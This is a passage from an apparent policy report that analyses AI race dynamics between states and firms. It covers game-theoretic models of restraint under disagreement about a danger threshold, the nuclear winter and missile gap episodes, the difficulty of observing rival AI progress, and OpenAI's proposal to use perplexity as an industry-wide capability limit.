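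The trailing state has much less to lose by racing, since it is likely to be beaten anyway. It pauses alongside a pausing leader only if it estimates C to be above about 3.6, and it pauses alone only if it estimates C to be above about 16.4. The next table applies these cutoffs to a worried state with C = 5 and an optimistic one with C = 1.

| Relative position | What is stable | Chance of disaster |
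|---|---|---|
| The states are level | Both race | 15% |
| The worried state leads | The worried state pauses and the optimist races | About 6% |
| The optimist leads | Both pause, or both race | 0% or 15% |

Restraint can therefore be stable if the optimistic state is ahead, but that state would break it if it were behind. A worried leader can reduce the danger by pausing, but it cannot persuade its rival to stop by setting an example. In this model, evidence that the threshold is close encourages restraint most if it convinces the state that is behind.

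*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) gives some support for the importance of falling behind. Participants chose between safe and unsafe development in a simulated race, and were drawn to unsafe development when it offered a chance to recover from a disadvantage. Their attitudes to risk did not significantly predict their later unsafe choices once the analysis controlled for race position and the history of play. The evidence is indirect, because participants faced a private risk instead of a shared disaster, and an attitude to risk is different from a belief about where danger begins.

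### Races with the threshold built in

*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026), models an explicit threshold. Two firms choose how fast to advance while safety research steadily raises the level of capability that is safe. There is no risk until the more advanced firm passes that level, after which a disaster can end both firms' profits at any time. Fudenberg and Koh use the term "pacing" for both firms advancing no faster than the safe level rises, and think their results might also apply to the United States and China.

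If two rival firms disagree about where the safety threshold is, they could follow the same rule and still come into conflict. Suppose that capability can rise by one point a month and that safety research raises the threshold by half a point a month. Both firms intend to race up to the threshold and then slow down to the speed of safety research. The worried firm believes that they have already reached it, while the optimist believes it is 20 points higher. The optimist sees no danger in racing for another 40 months, by which time it will be 20 points beyond what the worried firm considers safe. Both firms accept restraint, but the optimist expects to need it more than three years later than its rival does. An agreement to stop "at the danger point" would conceal this disagreement until the worried firm asked for the first slowdown.

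The firms could also agree on the threshold but disagree about how dangerous it is to cross. In the simplest version of the model, the disaster rate is constant above the threshold. Suppose a firm's profits grow by 2 for each unit of its own capability and shrink by 1 for each unit of its rival's, both in proportional terms, and safety advances at half the firms' top speed. If the firms start level, pacing forever is then an equilibrium only if the disaster rate is at least 0.5. If one firm believed the rate was 0.4 and the other believed it was 0.8, the first would expect more from racing forever than from pacing together, whatever its rival did.

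If the firms start level and the optimist races, the worried firm cannot reduce the danger, because the risk depends only on the more advanced firm. Slowing down would cost it profits without making anyone safer, so it races too, however high it thinks the disaster rate is. Roussel and colleagues' worried state, by contrast, can pause alone because it might still win and so prevent the disaster. One side's fear therefore has an effect only if a cautious state can still influence which system comes first.

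In Tan's model of a race already under way, the size of the disaster cancels out, so disagreement about its size has no effect, though disagreement about its likelihood does. If the winner takes everything and deployment costs 1, a country that sees a 90 percent chance of a safe system would rather lead than follow once the prize exceeds about 1.1, while a country that sees a 50 percent chance waits until the prize exceeds 2. If the prize grows as the technology improves, the more optimistic country is ready to deploy first, and the more worried one eventually becomes ready too.

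A state may not know whether its rival is an optimist. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study a related problem in which each firm suspects that the other is an irrational type that will never stop. A government that placed the danger threshold out of reach would never stop either, without being irrational. In one of their examples, with time measured in years, racing causes a disaster after one year on average, and news that a rival has stopped takes two years on average to arrive. If each firm puts the chance that the other would ever stop below about 9 percent, every equilibrium is a race to disaster. Between about 9 and 17 percent, immediate stopping and endless racing are both possible. Above 17 percent, stopping first becomes worthwhile if the rival is too likely to hold out. These percentages are low because the race in this example is so deadly.

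### The nuclear winter dispute

In the 1980s, scientists and strategists argued over the threshold for another shared disaster, nuclear winter. *Nuclear War and Climatic Catastrophe*, by the astronomer Carl Sagan (1983), warned that smoke from burning cities and dust from explosions would block sunlight and cool the northern continents enough to destroy most agriculture there. Sagan and four colleagues had calculated that the effects would be minor up to a certain number of explosions and then grow rapidly. Sagan put the threshold very roughly at 500 to 2,000 warheads, and lower if the targets were cities.

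The United States and the Soviet Union had around 18,000 strategic warheads between them, or 9 to 36 times Sagan's threshold. Sagan estimated that the American arsenal had passed it around 1953 and the Soviet one around 1966. Published warhead counts differed by far too little to affect the conclusion. In this report's terms, the superpowers' position was known but the threshold was uncertain.

Sagan argued that if the threshold was 2,000 warheads or less, a first strike would ruin the attacker even if the victim never fired back, because a convincing attack on the other side's missiles and bases would take between 2,200 and 4,500. This is shared-fate restraint in a pure form, since it does not rely on retaliation. But a government that put the threshold at 10,000 could conclude from the same arsenals that a first strike would leave the climate intact. Sagan recognized that his argument would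 restrain only leaders who accepted the science.

At first, the two sides seemed likely to agree. Time's *Two new portraits of doomsday add fuel to the arms debate* reported that Soviet scientists, speaking by satellite to a conference of some 600 people, said they had independently reached roughly the same conclusions as the Americans. But the calculations were simple, treating the atmosphere as a single column and ignoring the sideways movement of smoke. Sagan acknowledged that air circulation might reduce the cooling by about 30 percent, for example from 40°C to 30°C, which would still be catastrophic.

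Thompson and Schneider (1986), in *Nuclear winter reappraised*, argued that the cooling would probably be much milder than first predicted. Milder cooling would put the threshold for catastrophe, if a sharp one exists, at a higher number of warheads. The US General Accounting Office, which investigates government programmes for Congress, published a report on the uncertainties in the same year. *Nuclear Strategy and Nuclear Winter* cites both. More accurate warhead counts could not have settled the disagreement, and as Sagan had noted, nobody could run the decisive experiment more than once.

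It is hard to establish how far the theory of nuclear winter influenced Soviet or American policy. Both countries later made deep cuts in their arsenals, but the end of the Cold War gave them other reasons to do so. Johns Hopkins APL (2024), a US research laboratory, reports that debate and research largely died down after the Cold War. Scientists returned to the subject in the 2000s because India and Pakistan were expanding their arsenals, and predicted that even a regional war would significantly affect the climate. The laboratory finds, based on public information, that government interest has remained low.

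The episode is a limited test of shared-fate restraint. Both superpowers already had a strong reason not to attack, since each expected the other to retaliate, so it is unknown whether fear for the climate alone would have restrained them. The dispute does show that rivals can measure each other's position well, and even have scientists who largely agree, without settling where the danger begins.

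### Restraint without equal fear

An optimistic government may accept an agreement it does not think it needs for safety. Sagan observed that people widely agreed that nuclear arsenals needed large cuts but gave different reasons. A government that doubted nuclear winter could still want cuts to save money or lower the risk of war. Similarly, a government that thinks the AI danger threshold is far away might value an agreement because it brings trade or slows down its rival.

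In the RAND payoffs with c = 1, the optimist gains 1 by breaking mutual restraint. If restraint brings the optimist an extra benefit of more than 1, or breaking the agreement carries a penalty of more than 1, it no longer gains by accelerating. The two states are then in a coordination game, even though they still disagree about the danger.

The worried state could provide the benefit itself, for example by sharing technology for as long as both states held back, but the amount it can offer is limited. At c = 3, it is better off by 1 under mutual restraint than if it accelerated alone, so if it gave more than 1 it would be tempted to break the agreement. The optimist needs at least 1, which leaves no room to bargain. At c = 5, the worried state could give up to 3, and any transfer between 1 and 3 would make restraint stable. Strong fear on one side can therefore make up for weak fear on the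 other, because with transfers only the average of the two estimates has to be above 2. Without them, the lower estimate has to be above 2.

Sharing the prize has a similar effect in the model of Roussel and colleagues. Suppose the loser would receive 30 percent of the prize (W = 0.7) and the states are level. The cutoff for pausing alongside a pausing rival falls from about 1.6 to 0.8, so an optimist with C = 1 is now willing to pause if its rival does. If the worried state puts C at 5, both states can pause, though a mutual race is also stable. If it puts C at 10, it is above the cutoff for pausing even against a racing rival, which has fallen from 8.9 to 5.9, so it pauses whatever the optimist does. The optimist then prefers to pause too, which makes a mutual pause the only stable outcome. Without sharing, the worried state would have paused alone.

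Benefits that arrive before anyone builds the dangerous system can also keep an optimist from accelerating. In the repeated version of the RAND game, suppose that each round has a 90 percent chance of passing without AGI, and that each country commits to one pace until AGI arrives. An optimist with c = 1 will keep to the baseline pace if it gets at least about 0.11 more per round from restraint than from accelerating alone. If the chance of no arrival is only 50 percent, the difference has to be at least 1 per round, because the optimist can expect fewer rounds in which to collect the benefit.

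Fudenberg and Koh's analysis of pacing allows for the same possibility. When the risk is not too high, the threat of an endless race can keep both firms pacing if and only if each expects to do at least as well from pacing as from the race. That comparison includes profits as well as danger, so a firm that fears disaster less can still meet the condition if pacing is profitable enough.

If an agreement depends on such benefits, they have to grow as the prize grows. If A doubled to 20 in the RAND example, raising the dividing line for c to 4.5, the optimist would need benefits worth 3.5 instead of 1 to remain in the agreement. A trade deal worth 1 would no longer be enough, even if neither government had changed its mind about where the danger lies.

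## What happens when rivals misjudge each other's progress?

In the examples so far, rivals disagreed about where the danger begins but knew how advanced each other's systems were. Real governments have to estimate each other's progress from public tests, intelligence reports and what companies choose to reveal. A mistake about a rival's position distorts estimates of both how close the rival is to a disaster and how close it is to winning the race.

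Suppose State A puts the danger threshold at 100 and its own systems at 85, and its estimate of how far its rival's systems are from the threshold has a standard deviation of 10. The rival's systems are really at 75. If A estimated this correctly, it would see a 0.6 percent chance that they were past the threshold and would think itself 10 points ahead. If A wrongly put them at 95, it would see a 31 percent chance of danger and think itself 10 points behind. The overestimate would make A more afraid of both the technology and losing to its rival.

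These two fears have opposite effects. In the unequal race modelled by Roussel and colleagues, a leading state pauses alongside its rival however small C, the harm of a disaster, but a trailing state does so only if it puts C above about 3.6. A leader that puts C at 3 will therefore pause if it knows it is ahead, but race if it wrongly believes the positions are reversed. It would pause despite that mistake only if the mistake also raised its estimate of C above about 3.6.

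Fear of other people's AI can also become an argument for developing AI faster. Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, who calls the need for defences against other AI the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly, but warns against using this need as an excuse for recklessness.

A government that wrongly thinks its rival is far behind sees little danger abroad and little need to hurry. So it may be careful at home, but it is also likely to be surprised by its rival's progress.

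### A race between safety and speed

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, study how knowledge of a rival's strength changes the danger. Two states compete to develop a powerful technology, and each decides how much effort to put into safety instead of speed. Their model has five main quantities:

- **Capability (x)** is the research strength a state starts with. Every value between 0 and μ is equally likely.
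- **Safety (s)** is each state's choice, from 0 to 1. The winner's technology works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.
- **Performance (k)** is capability minus safety, so extra care slows a state down.
- **Enmity (η)** is how much a state minds its rival's success. A successful winner gets 1 and the loser gets 1 − η, while a disaster leaves both with 0.
- **Decisiveness (m)** is how surely a small lead in performance wins the race.

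The chance that state i beats state j is:

1 / (1 + e^(−m(kᵢ − kⱼ)))

If m is 1, a performance lead of 0.1 gives a state a 52 percent chance of winning. If m is 10, the chance is 73 percent, and if m is 50, it is over 99 percent.

Decisiveness can change as a technology develops, as Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate with the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, so nobody could tell how much extra effort would achieve. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed enough for the United States to forecast when it would have a bomb, and it greatly increased its spending.

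States gain more from reducing safety when decisiveness (m) is high. If one of two evenly matched states reduces its safety by 0.1, its chance of winning rises by about 5 percentage points when m is 2 and about 23 points when m is 10. If both know they are evenly matched, each chooses a safety level of 2/(ηm) in the model, capped at 1. With η = 0.9, both are fully safe when m is below about 2.2. They choose 0.44 at m = 5, which gives a 56 percent chance of disaster, and 0.22 at m = 10, which gives a 78 percent chance.

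The model has no danger threshold. A rival's capability affects only the odds of winning, and the danger depends entirely on how much care the winner takes. The model therefore includes only one of the two effects of position and leaves out the fear that a rival's systems are dangerous simply because they are advanced.

### Private and public knowledge

Emery-Xu and colleagues compare a race in which each state knows only its own capability with one in which both capabilities are public. (They also examine the case in which no state knows even its own.) When capabilities are private, a strong state can guess that it is probably ahead and be careful, while a weak state guesses that it is behind and takes risks. When capabilities are public, how careful the states are depends on the gap between them. They take more care if they learn that they are far apart, since cutting safety would hardly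 change the result, and less if they learn that they are close, because a little extra speed could decide the race.

The second reaction is easiest to see in the limiting case where m is infinite and the better performer always wins. The leader's safety is then

the smaller of 1 and lead / η

where the lead is the difference in capability. With η = 0.9, a lead of 0.45 gives a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50 percent. A lead of 0.09 gives a safety level of 0.1, and the chance of disaster is 90 percent. Only a leader that is at least 0.9 ahead can be completely safe without risking defeat.

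When the lead is 0.45, for example, the trailing state sets its safety at 0.05, which leaves the leader barely ahead in performance. The trailing state could win by cutting its safety slightly further, but it would then have less than a 5 percent chance of a success worth 1, an expected payoff below 0.05. If it loses, it has a 50 percent chance of a rival's success worth 0.1, an expected payoff of 0.05. It therefore gains nothing by taking more risk. The leader can't raise its safety above 0.5 without losing the race.

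Emery-Xu and colleagues find that, with μ = 1.44 and η = 0.9, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge when decisiveness (m) is low but riskier above about m = 6. As decisiveness falls, evenly matched rivals who know they are level quickly lose their reason to cut corners. States that cannot see each other's progress respond more slowly, because a weak state still suspects that its rival is well ahead.

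*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk* builds on a finding by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, that teams racing to build AI can create more danger when they know more about each other. Their model assumes that the team with the best performance always wins. The table shows the model's chance of disaster for two teams. When μ is large, differences in capability matter more than any speed a team can gain by skimping on safety.

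| Enmity | μ | Private knowledge | Public knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 56% | 42% |
| 0.9 | 1.44 | 49.5% | 49.5% |
| 0.9 | 3 | 13% | 27% |
| 0.9 | 6 | 3% | 14% |

When capabilities are private, the winner takes risks only if it is weak, and a weak team wins only if the other team is weak too. When capabilities are public, the winner may take risks whenever the two teams are close in capability. Raising μ makes it much less likely that both teams are weak, but only somewhat less likely that they are close. Doubling μ from 3 to 6 therefore cuts the danger to a quarter in the private case and to about half in the public case.

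The second row uses Emery-Xu and colleagues' values and shows almost no difference. At those values, public knowledge does the most extra harm when a race is highly decisive but luck still plays some part.

The conclusion that distant rivals relax also depends on the design of the model. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a paper from the research organization GovAI, analyses when states deploy a technology before learning how to make it safe. If the rivals are very hostile and the trailing state is fairly close behind, the trailing state gambles on an unsafe deployment, and the shared risk falls if it catches up. In the limiting case above, however, closing the gap always makes the leader less careful. A government can't use either result to decide what to do until it knows whether its rival would gamble from behind.

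The loser may also cause an accident before the race is over. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the danger rises if both states' tests carry risk. Each state then takes less care, because part of the benefit of its caution goes to its rival.

### When the estimate is wrong

A state that does not know its rival's capability may still judge the odds accurately. A state can also be confident in a wrong estimate. The limiting formula for the leader's safety extends to this second case.

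Suppose the trailing state knows the real lead and assumes the leader does too, but the leader may have the wrong figure. The results below are for η = 0.9.

| Real lead | Leader's estimate | Leader's safety | Winner | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.5 | Leader | 50% |
| 0.45 | 0.09 | 0.1 | Leader | 90% |
| 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.1 | Leader | 90% |
| 0.09 | 0.45 | 0.5 | Trailing state | 99% |

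A leader that overestimates its rival gives up most of its safety when it would have won anyway. If it underestimates its rival instead, it is too careful and loses, because the rival believed the race was close and cut its own safety to 0.01.

In that last case, the outcome would be better if the trailing state noticed the mistake. It could then win with its safety just below 0.41, and the chance of disaster would be about 59 percent, compared with 90 percent if both sides knew the truth. So the danger depends on what each side thinks the other believes, as well as on the estimates themselves.

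### The missile gap

During the Cold War, the United States greatly overestimated the number of Soviet intercontinental ballistic missiles. Emery-Xu and colleagues use this "missile gap" as a historical example. In October 1957, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union would have hundreds as early as 1959. When the United States discovered its mistake in 1961, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4.

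Emery-Xu and colleagues interpret Khrushchev's boast as an attempt to discourage the Americans by persuading them that they were far behind. Because he offered no proof, the boast spurred them on instead. The United States tested its first intercontinental missile in 1958 and had more than 1,000 by 1965. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that the Soviet Union might have prevented a dangerous race by credibly disclosing its capabilities.

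The false estimate may have helped start the American build-up, but it cannot by itself explain why the arsenal grew another 25-fold after 1961, when the government knew that it was ahead by ten to one. Programmes, budgets and fears of future Soviet production could all have continued after the mistake was corrected. The example also concerns the number of missiles, whereas the model is about how carefully states develop a new technology.

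Other cases show that secrecy and openness can each worsen a race or help prevent one. The Soviet Union launched the first satellite, Sputnik, in October 1957. The United States had underestimated Soviet progress and given its own programme low priority. It then sped up its work and launched a satellite four months later. South Africa built six nuclear weapons in secret between 1979 and 1990 without prompting its rivals to do the same. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite Sputnik as a case where public knowledge made a close race worse, and South Africa as one where secrecy avoided a race.

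The atomic bomb is closer to shared-fate restraint, because some of its builders feared it might ignite the atmosphere. They also feared Germany would build one first. Albert Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known the Germans would fail. His overestimate of Germany's progress had outweighed his reluctance, though his support was only one of many influences on the American decision.

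### How far behind is China?

Public estimates of China's position in AI vary widely. Epoch AI finds that every model at the frontier of its capabilities index since 2023 has come from the United States. Chinese models have trailed by 7 months on average, and the gap has ranged from 4 to 14 months. In written testimony to a US House committee, Chan put the lag at several months or more. This is an expert's assessment, not an official US government estimate.

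By contrast, Stanford University's 2026 AI Index reports that the gap in model performance has "effectively closed", according to Business Today (2026). American and Chinese models have traded the lead several times since early 2025, and in March 2026 Anthropic's best model was ahead by just 2.7 percent. Stanford and Epoch AI both rely on published models but disagree about whether a Chinese model has ever led, and much of the disagreement about position comes from the choice of scale.

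A lag in months is also hard to convert into a capability gap, because the speed of progress changes. The best score on Epoch AI's index grew almost twice as fast over a recent two-year period as over the two years before. Suppose the best American system is at 95, the threshold is at 100 and the standard deviation of the margin is 10. If the frontier has advanced by one point a month, a rival seven months behind is at 88 and has a 12 percent chance of being past the threshold. If it has advanced by two points a month, the same rival is at 81 and has a 3 percent chance. But in both cases the rival will reach 95 in seven months if it follows the same path.

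How much a given lag matters for winning can also depend on the pace of research. If AI systems sped up research tenfold, as in the intelligence recursion described earlier, a seven-month head start could be worth almost six years of ordinary progress, so a gap that looks small today might decide the race. Nobody can reliably convert months of lag into the leads used by Emery-Xu and colleagues, so their cutoff of m = 6 does not settle whether the United States and China would be safer knowing more about each other.

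Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are easier to measure than most. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best of them have trailed the best closed models by four months and 8 points on average. This comparison is a useful check on Chinese progress because leading Chinese companies increasingly release their models openly, but it doesn't cover anything they haven't released.

American companies also withhold some models from release. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology publication 机器之心, describes charts Anthropic released in December 2026 that include three unreleased models, from August, September and November. The November model scores well above Fable 5.2, the company's strongest released model. A chart OpenAI published two weeks earlier includes one unreleased model. A Chinese analyst who looked only at public products would have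 underestimated both companies.

A company's internal models can shape its expectations long before outsiders can test the models. In his essay *An Alien Mind*, the OpenAI scientist Pachocki cites internal results to explain why he strongly expects that rapid progress could continue until AI systems improve themselves. A rival government has to decide whether to believe this forecast without seeing those results.

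### Can a government see a superintelligence project?

Spies and satellites might fill some of these gaps. MAIM, the deterrence by sabotage described earlier, works only if states notice a rival's bid for superintelligence in time. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), a commentary by Jason Ross Arnold in AI Frontiers, gives four reasons they might not.

Chips, computing power and data centres are the easiest things to observe, but better algorithms can produce a leap without a visible build-up. The Chinese company DeepSeek developed its R1 model, released in January 2025, with far less infrastructure than leading American developers used, and senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised. Progress may also come in bursts too short for intelligence agencies to follow, and the work may be spread across many laboratories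 and sites. A government that spies on a rival's project to judge its progress may look as if it is trying to steal the technology, which gives the rival a reason to hide more.

Arnold distinguishes two kinds of mistake. The United States might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud computing service and wrongly conclude that China was racing towards superintelligence. Or it might miss a new model design and fail to respond to a real breakthrough. A state that fears sabotage also has a reason to understate its progress, the opposite of Khrushchev's bluff about Soviet missiles. Its rival must therefore guess whether a misleading claim is more likely to overstate or understate progress.

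More recent evidence supports Arnold's doubts about computing power as a guide. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, said people often overestimate the computing power used to train the company's models. Most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. An analyst who assumed that such models required much more computing power would underestimate what a rival with fewer chips could build.

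Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs are dangers of any race to superintelligence, whether or not states adopt MAIM. They expect an intelligence recursion to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave rivals time to act. Frontier projects also need data centres that are too large and hot to put underground easily. Hendrycks and Khoja also want states to verify where chips are and carry out AI-assisted inspections of data centres.

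This reply helps defend MAIM, but it does less to solve the problem of observation. If rivals' progress is hard to see in any race, it is also hard to see for two governments that would like to hold back. Inspecting a large data centre can reveal its computing power but could miss a new algorithm, which may fit in a few files. To estimate position, inspectors would need to test the models themselves, and governments may be reluctant to allow that.

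### The perplexity proposal

On 22 November 2026, Pachocki proposed perplexity, where lower scores are better, as a common yardstick for developers. OpenAI published the scores of its own models from GPT-3.5 onwards, although this gave competitors a clearer view of its progress. In *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, Stanciuc (2026) described the plan as a call for limits across the industry. On 30 November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman went further and called on laboratories to agree on how intelligent superintelligence may become, with new safeguards before each step up (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

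Pachocki matches levels of log-perplexity to abilities that appeared in OpenAI's models. 杨 (2026) summarizes these matches in *OpenAI 公开大模型 “困惑度” 内部数据，呼吁以该指标建立 AI 行业安全发展红线*.

| Log-perplexity | What OpenAI's models could do |
|---|---|
| About 0.99 | Hold a fluent conversation (GPT-3.5) |
| About 0.91 | Reason effectively step by step (GPT-4) |
| Below 0.8 | Make major advances in cybersecurity and higher mathematics |
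| About 0.76 | Solve mathematical problems that had long been open |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | Unknown |

Pachocki expects further transformative abilities in the last range, but does not know what they will be and says that current tests may not cover them. This range is the closest thing in the proposal to a danger threshold, but it marks where abilities become unknown, which may not be where people would lose control.

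This range could be close. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. At the faster rate, a developer would get from 0.76 to 0.70 in less than five months, rather than the 2.7 years it would take at the older rate. An agreement that seemed to leave plenty of room in 2025 might need to take effect almost at once.

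The acceleration may be partly a measurement error. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubts this but reports that the philosopher Toby Ord is concerned about it, and that OpenAI admits its test used only a small amount of text. Mowshowitz also notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores, although GPT-5.2 came out almost three years later and is much more capable.

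### Anthropic's objections

Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December by publishing the company's own perplexity trend and offering to work on shared measures. Kaplan considers perplexity excellent for research because it can forecast how strong a model will be after its first stage of training. But it is a problem when developers use it as a limit, because it leaves out reinforcement learning.

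According to Anthropic, Lorica describes two ways a limit could therefore backfire. Companies would have an incentive to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems. They could also use the waiting time to discover better training methods, which would make the next model they could build more powerful while their perplexity stayed the same.

Larsen and colleagues call this unused progress an overhang. If a company broke the limit, or the industry relaxed it, capabilities could jump. Someone could also steal the new methods and use them elsewhere. A country's low current position may therefore be poor evidence of how long its rivals have to react. Two countries could both be at 90 on the capability scale, but one might have methods ready that would take it to 110 within weeks.

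Developers could also cheat. Larsen and colleagues give the example of a capable model that never produces the letter Z. Its perplexity on ordinary text would be infinite, so it would seem to be far below any limit. Auditors would catch such a crude trick, but subtler ones might be hard to tell from legitimate changes in training. Larsen and colleagues still favour the proposal if a reasonable third party judges compliance. They think this party could fairly easily create a common set of text for testing every company's models. They would also like the proposal to restrict improvements in training methods.

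### What a common scale could settle

If American and Chinese developers tested their models on the same text under supervision, both governments would know much better where those models stood. A claim like Khrushchev's would be easier to check, and each side could see whether the other was speeding up. But the test would cover only the models that developers handed over, so each government would still need some assurance that its rival was not training a better one elsewhere.

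Even with this measurement, governments could disagree about where the danger begins. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's chart. Two governments could therefore agree that a model scores 0.70 and still disagree about whether people can control it. Their agreement on the model's position would also be incomplete, because even a trusted score would not measure how much the model had gained from reinforcement learning.

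Better measurement might make a race more dangerous. If a common scale showed that the United States and China were almost level, and both believed that a small lead would be decisive, the results of Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that they would cut back on safety. Those results assume that the two states cannot make agreements. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that information can have a different effect when agreements are possible, because each state can make its own restraint depend on what it sees the other do. It may therefore be safer for governments to agree on a limit before they publish their scores, so that each can use the scores to check that the other is keeping to it. If they publish first, a narrow gap may persuade both to race.

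## What happens when each side is sure of a different answer?

Two governments can measure each other's systems accurately and hear each other's arguments, yet each remain sure that the other is wrong about the danger. Suppose both know that a race would take the leading systems to 90 on the capability scale. State A puts the danger threshold at 80 and State B puts it at 100, each with a standard deviation of 5. A sees a 98 percent chance that a race would cross the threshold, while B sees a 2 percent chance. This confident disagreement depends on narrow uncertainty ranges as well as conflicting best guesses.

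### Likelihood and confidence

US intelligence agencies try to keep the likelihood of an event separate from their confidence in the estimate. *Analytic Standards* (2015), Directive 203 of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, gives percentages for words of likelihood, such as 5 to 20 percent for "very unlikely". Confidence reflects the basis for a judgement, including the quantity and quality of the sources and how well analysts understand the subject. Analysts must not give both in the same sentence. Research from the National Intelligence University found that such sentences had confused senior officials.

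*Assessing Uncertainty in Intelligence* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2012) uses a coin to illustrate the difference between confidence and probability. An analyst can be highly confident that the chance of heads is one in two without having any idea how the coin will land. But agencies easily confuse the two. A 2007 US estimate of Iran's nuclear programme defined confidence by the quality of the evidence, then used the word 19 times in its main findings to convey how probable something was. Readers told that analysts had "moderate confidence" that Iran had not restarted its weapons programme could not tell whether the chance that it had was 20 percent or 60 percent.

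*Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2017) distinguishes three things that confidence can mean: the reliability of the evidence, the range of reasonable opinion, and how much further study might change the estimate. The standard deviations in the example above describe only the range of values each government takes seriously. A government with strong prior assumptions can have a narrow range even with very little evidence.

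In 2007, US analysts were virtually certain that a reactor in Syria was part of a weapons programme, but they could not find the programme's other parts. The CIA's director therefore told President Bush that he had low confidence in that judgement, and Bush decided not to strike. Under President Obama, one senior official put the chance that Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Pakistan at 95 percent, and another put it at 60 percent. Obama first asked for more intelligence, then ordered the raid after the agencies had run out of practical ways to learn more.

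Friedman and Zeckhauser also asked 223 national security professionals to judge a proposed hostage rescue, a drone strike and a restriction on air travel. On a seven-point scale, support for gathering more information averaged 4.3 when analysts largely agreed and did not expect further study to change their assessment. It averaged at least 5.0 when analysts disagreed, expected a change, or both. In a dispute over AI, the same wish for more information could lead a government to postpone either a race or an agreement that would prevent one.

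### When doubt makes a state less careful

Whether a government becomes more careful as it loses confidence depends on which side of the threshold its best guess falls. The table shows the probability that each state in the opening example assigns to a race ending past the threshold.

| Standard deviation | State A (threshold at 80) | State B (threshold at 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 98% | 2% |
| 20 | 69% | 31% |
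| 50 | 58% | 42% |

Doubt moves both estimates towards 50 percent. B becomes more worried because it now takes seriously that the threshold may be below 90, while A becomes less worried because it takes seriously that the threshold may be above 90.

Suppose, as before, that each country loses 30 in a disaster. When the standard deviation rises from 5 to 20, B's expected loss rises from 0.7 to 9.3. It passes 2, the dividing line in the RAND example, at a standard deviation of about 6.7. So as B becomes less certain, it goes from always racing to holding back if its rival does.

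A's expected loss falls from 29.3 to 20.7, which is still far above the dividing line of 2, so A's choice doesn't change. If winning were worth 100 more than losing, instead of 8, the dividing line would be 25, and the same increase in doubt would lead A to race.

Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain than You Think*, analysed more than 60,000 assessments by national security officials from over forty NATO allies and partners. The officials were overwhelmingly overconfident, although two minutes of training significantly improved their performance. Many scholars consider overconfidence a cause of war, because leaders who overrate their chances are more willing to fight. The sample is weak evidence about Chinese officials, but the results give little reason to assume that a government's certainty about AI reflects strong evidence.

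### Why confident disagreement is puzzling

If B knows that A's analysts are competent and well informed, B should treat their estimate of 98 percent as evidence. B's estimate should likewise make A reconsider its own. Econlib (2015) quotes the economists Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson, who call another person's opinion a powerful summary of everything that person knows.

Suppose two people have a common prior, meaning that they would hold the same beliefs if they had the same information. *Agreeing to Disagree* (Aumann, 1976) proves that if their estimates of an event's probability are common knowledge, the estimates must be equal, even if they have seen entirely different evidence.

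Aumann gives the example of two people who initially consider every possible bias of a coin equally likely. Each privately tosses it once. One sees heads and puts the chance of heads on the next toss at two-thirds, while the other sees tails and puts it at one-third. When they tell each other these estimates, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to one-half.

If the estimates of 98 and 2 percent were common knowledge, both governments would know that the truth lay within some set of possible situations. A's evidence would lead it to an estimate of 98 percent in every situation in that set, so the average chance of danger across the set would have to be 98 percent. By the same reasoning about B, the average would have to be 2 percent. Two governments with a common prior must calculate the same average, so the two estimates cannot be common knowledge.

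States may not meet the theorem's conditions. Their priors may differ, for instance if one government has always assumed that engineers can control whatever they build. The game theorist John Harsanyi argued that rational people who had always received the same information would have no basis for different beliefs. Aumann recognized that the theorem might count against this view, since people who respect each other do disagree about probabilities. But he added that they may suspect each other of systematic bias. B could dismiss A's warning as habitual pessimism, and A could dismiss B's reply as wishful thinking.

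Secrecy can prevent estimates from becoming common knowledge. Spies may tell each government what the other believes without revealing how much the other knows about its beliefs. Aumann shows why this matters with an example of four equally likely cases, which we can adapt to two states. Suppose cases 1 and 4 are dangerous. State A can tell only whether the true case is one of the first two or one of the last two, and State B can tell only whether it is case 4.

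If case 1 is true, A knows only that it is case 1 or 2 and puts the chance of danger at one-half. B knows only that it is case 1, 2 or 3 and puts the chance at one-third. Each can work out the other's estimate, but B doesn't know that A can, because B can't rule out case 3, in which A would not know B's estimate. If A credibly said that it knew B's estimate, B would rule out case 3 and move to one-half.

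For public statements to create common knowledge, each government also has to believe the other. A government that plans to accelerate its AI development benefits if its rival holds back, so it has a reason to claim a fear of AI that it doesn't feel. A government that wants something in return for its restraint may instead pretend to be less worried than it is.

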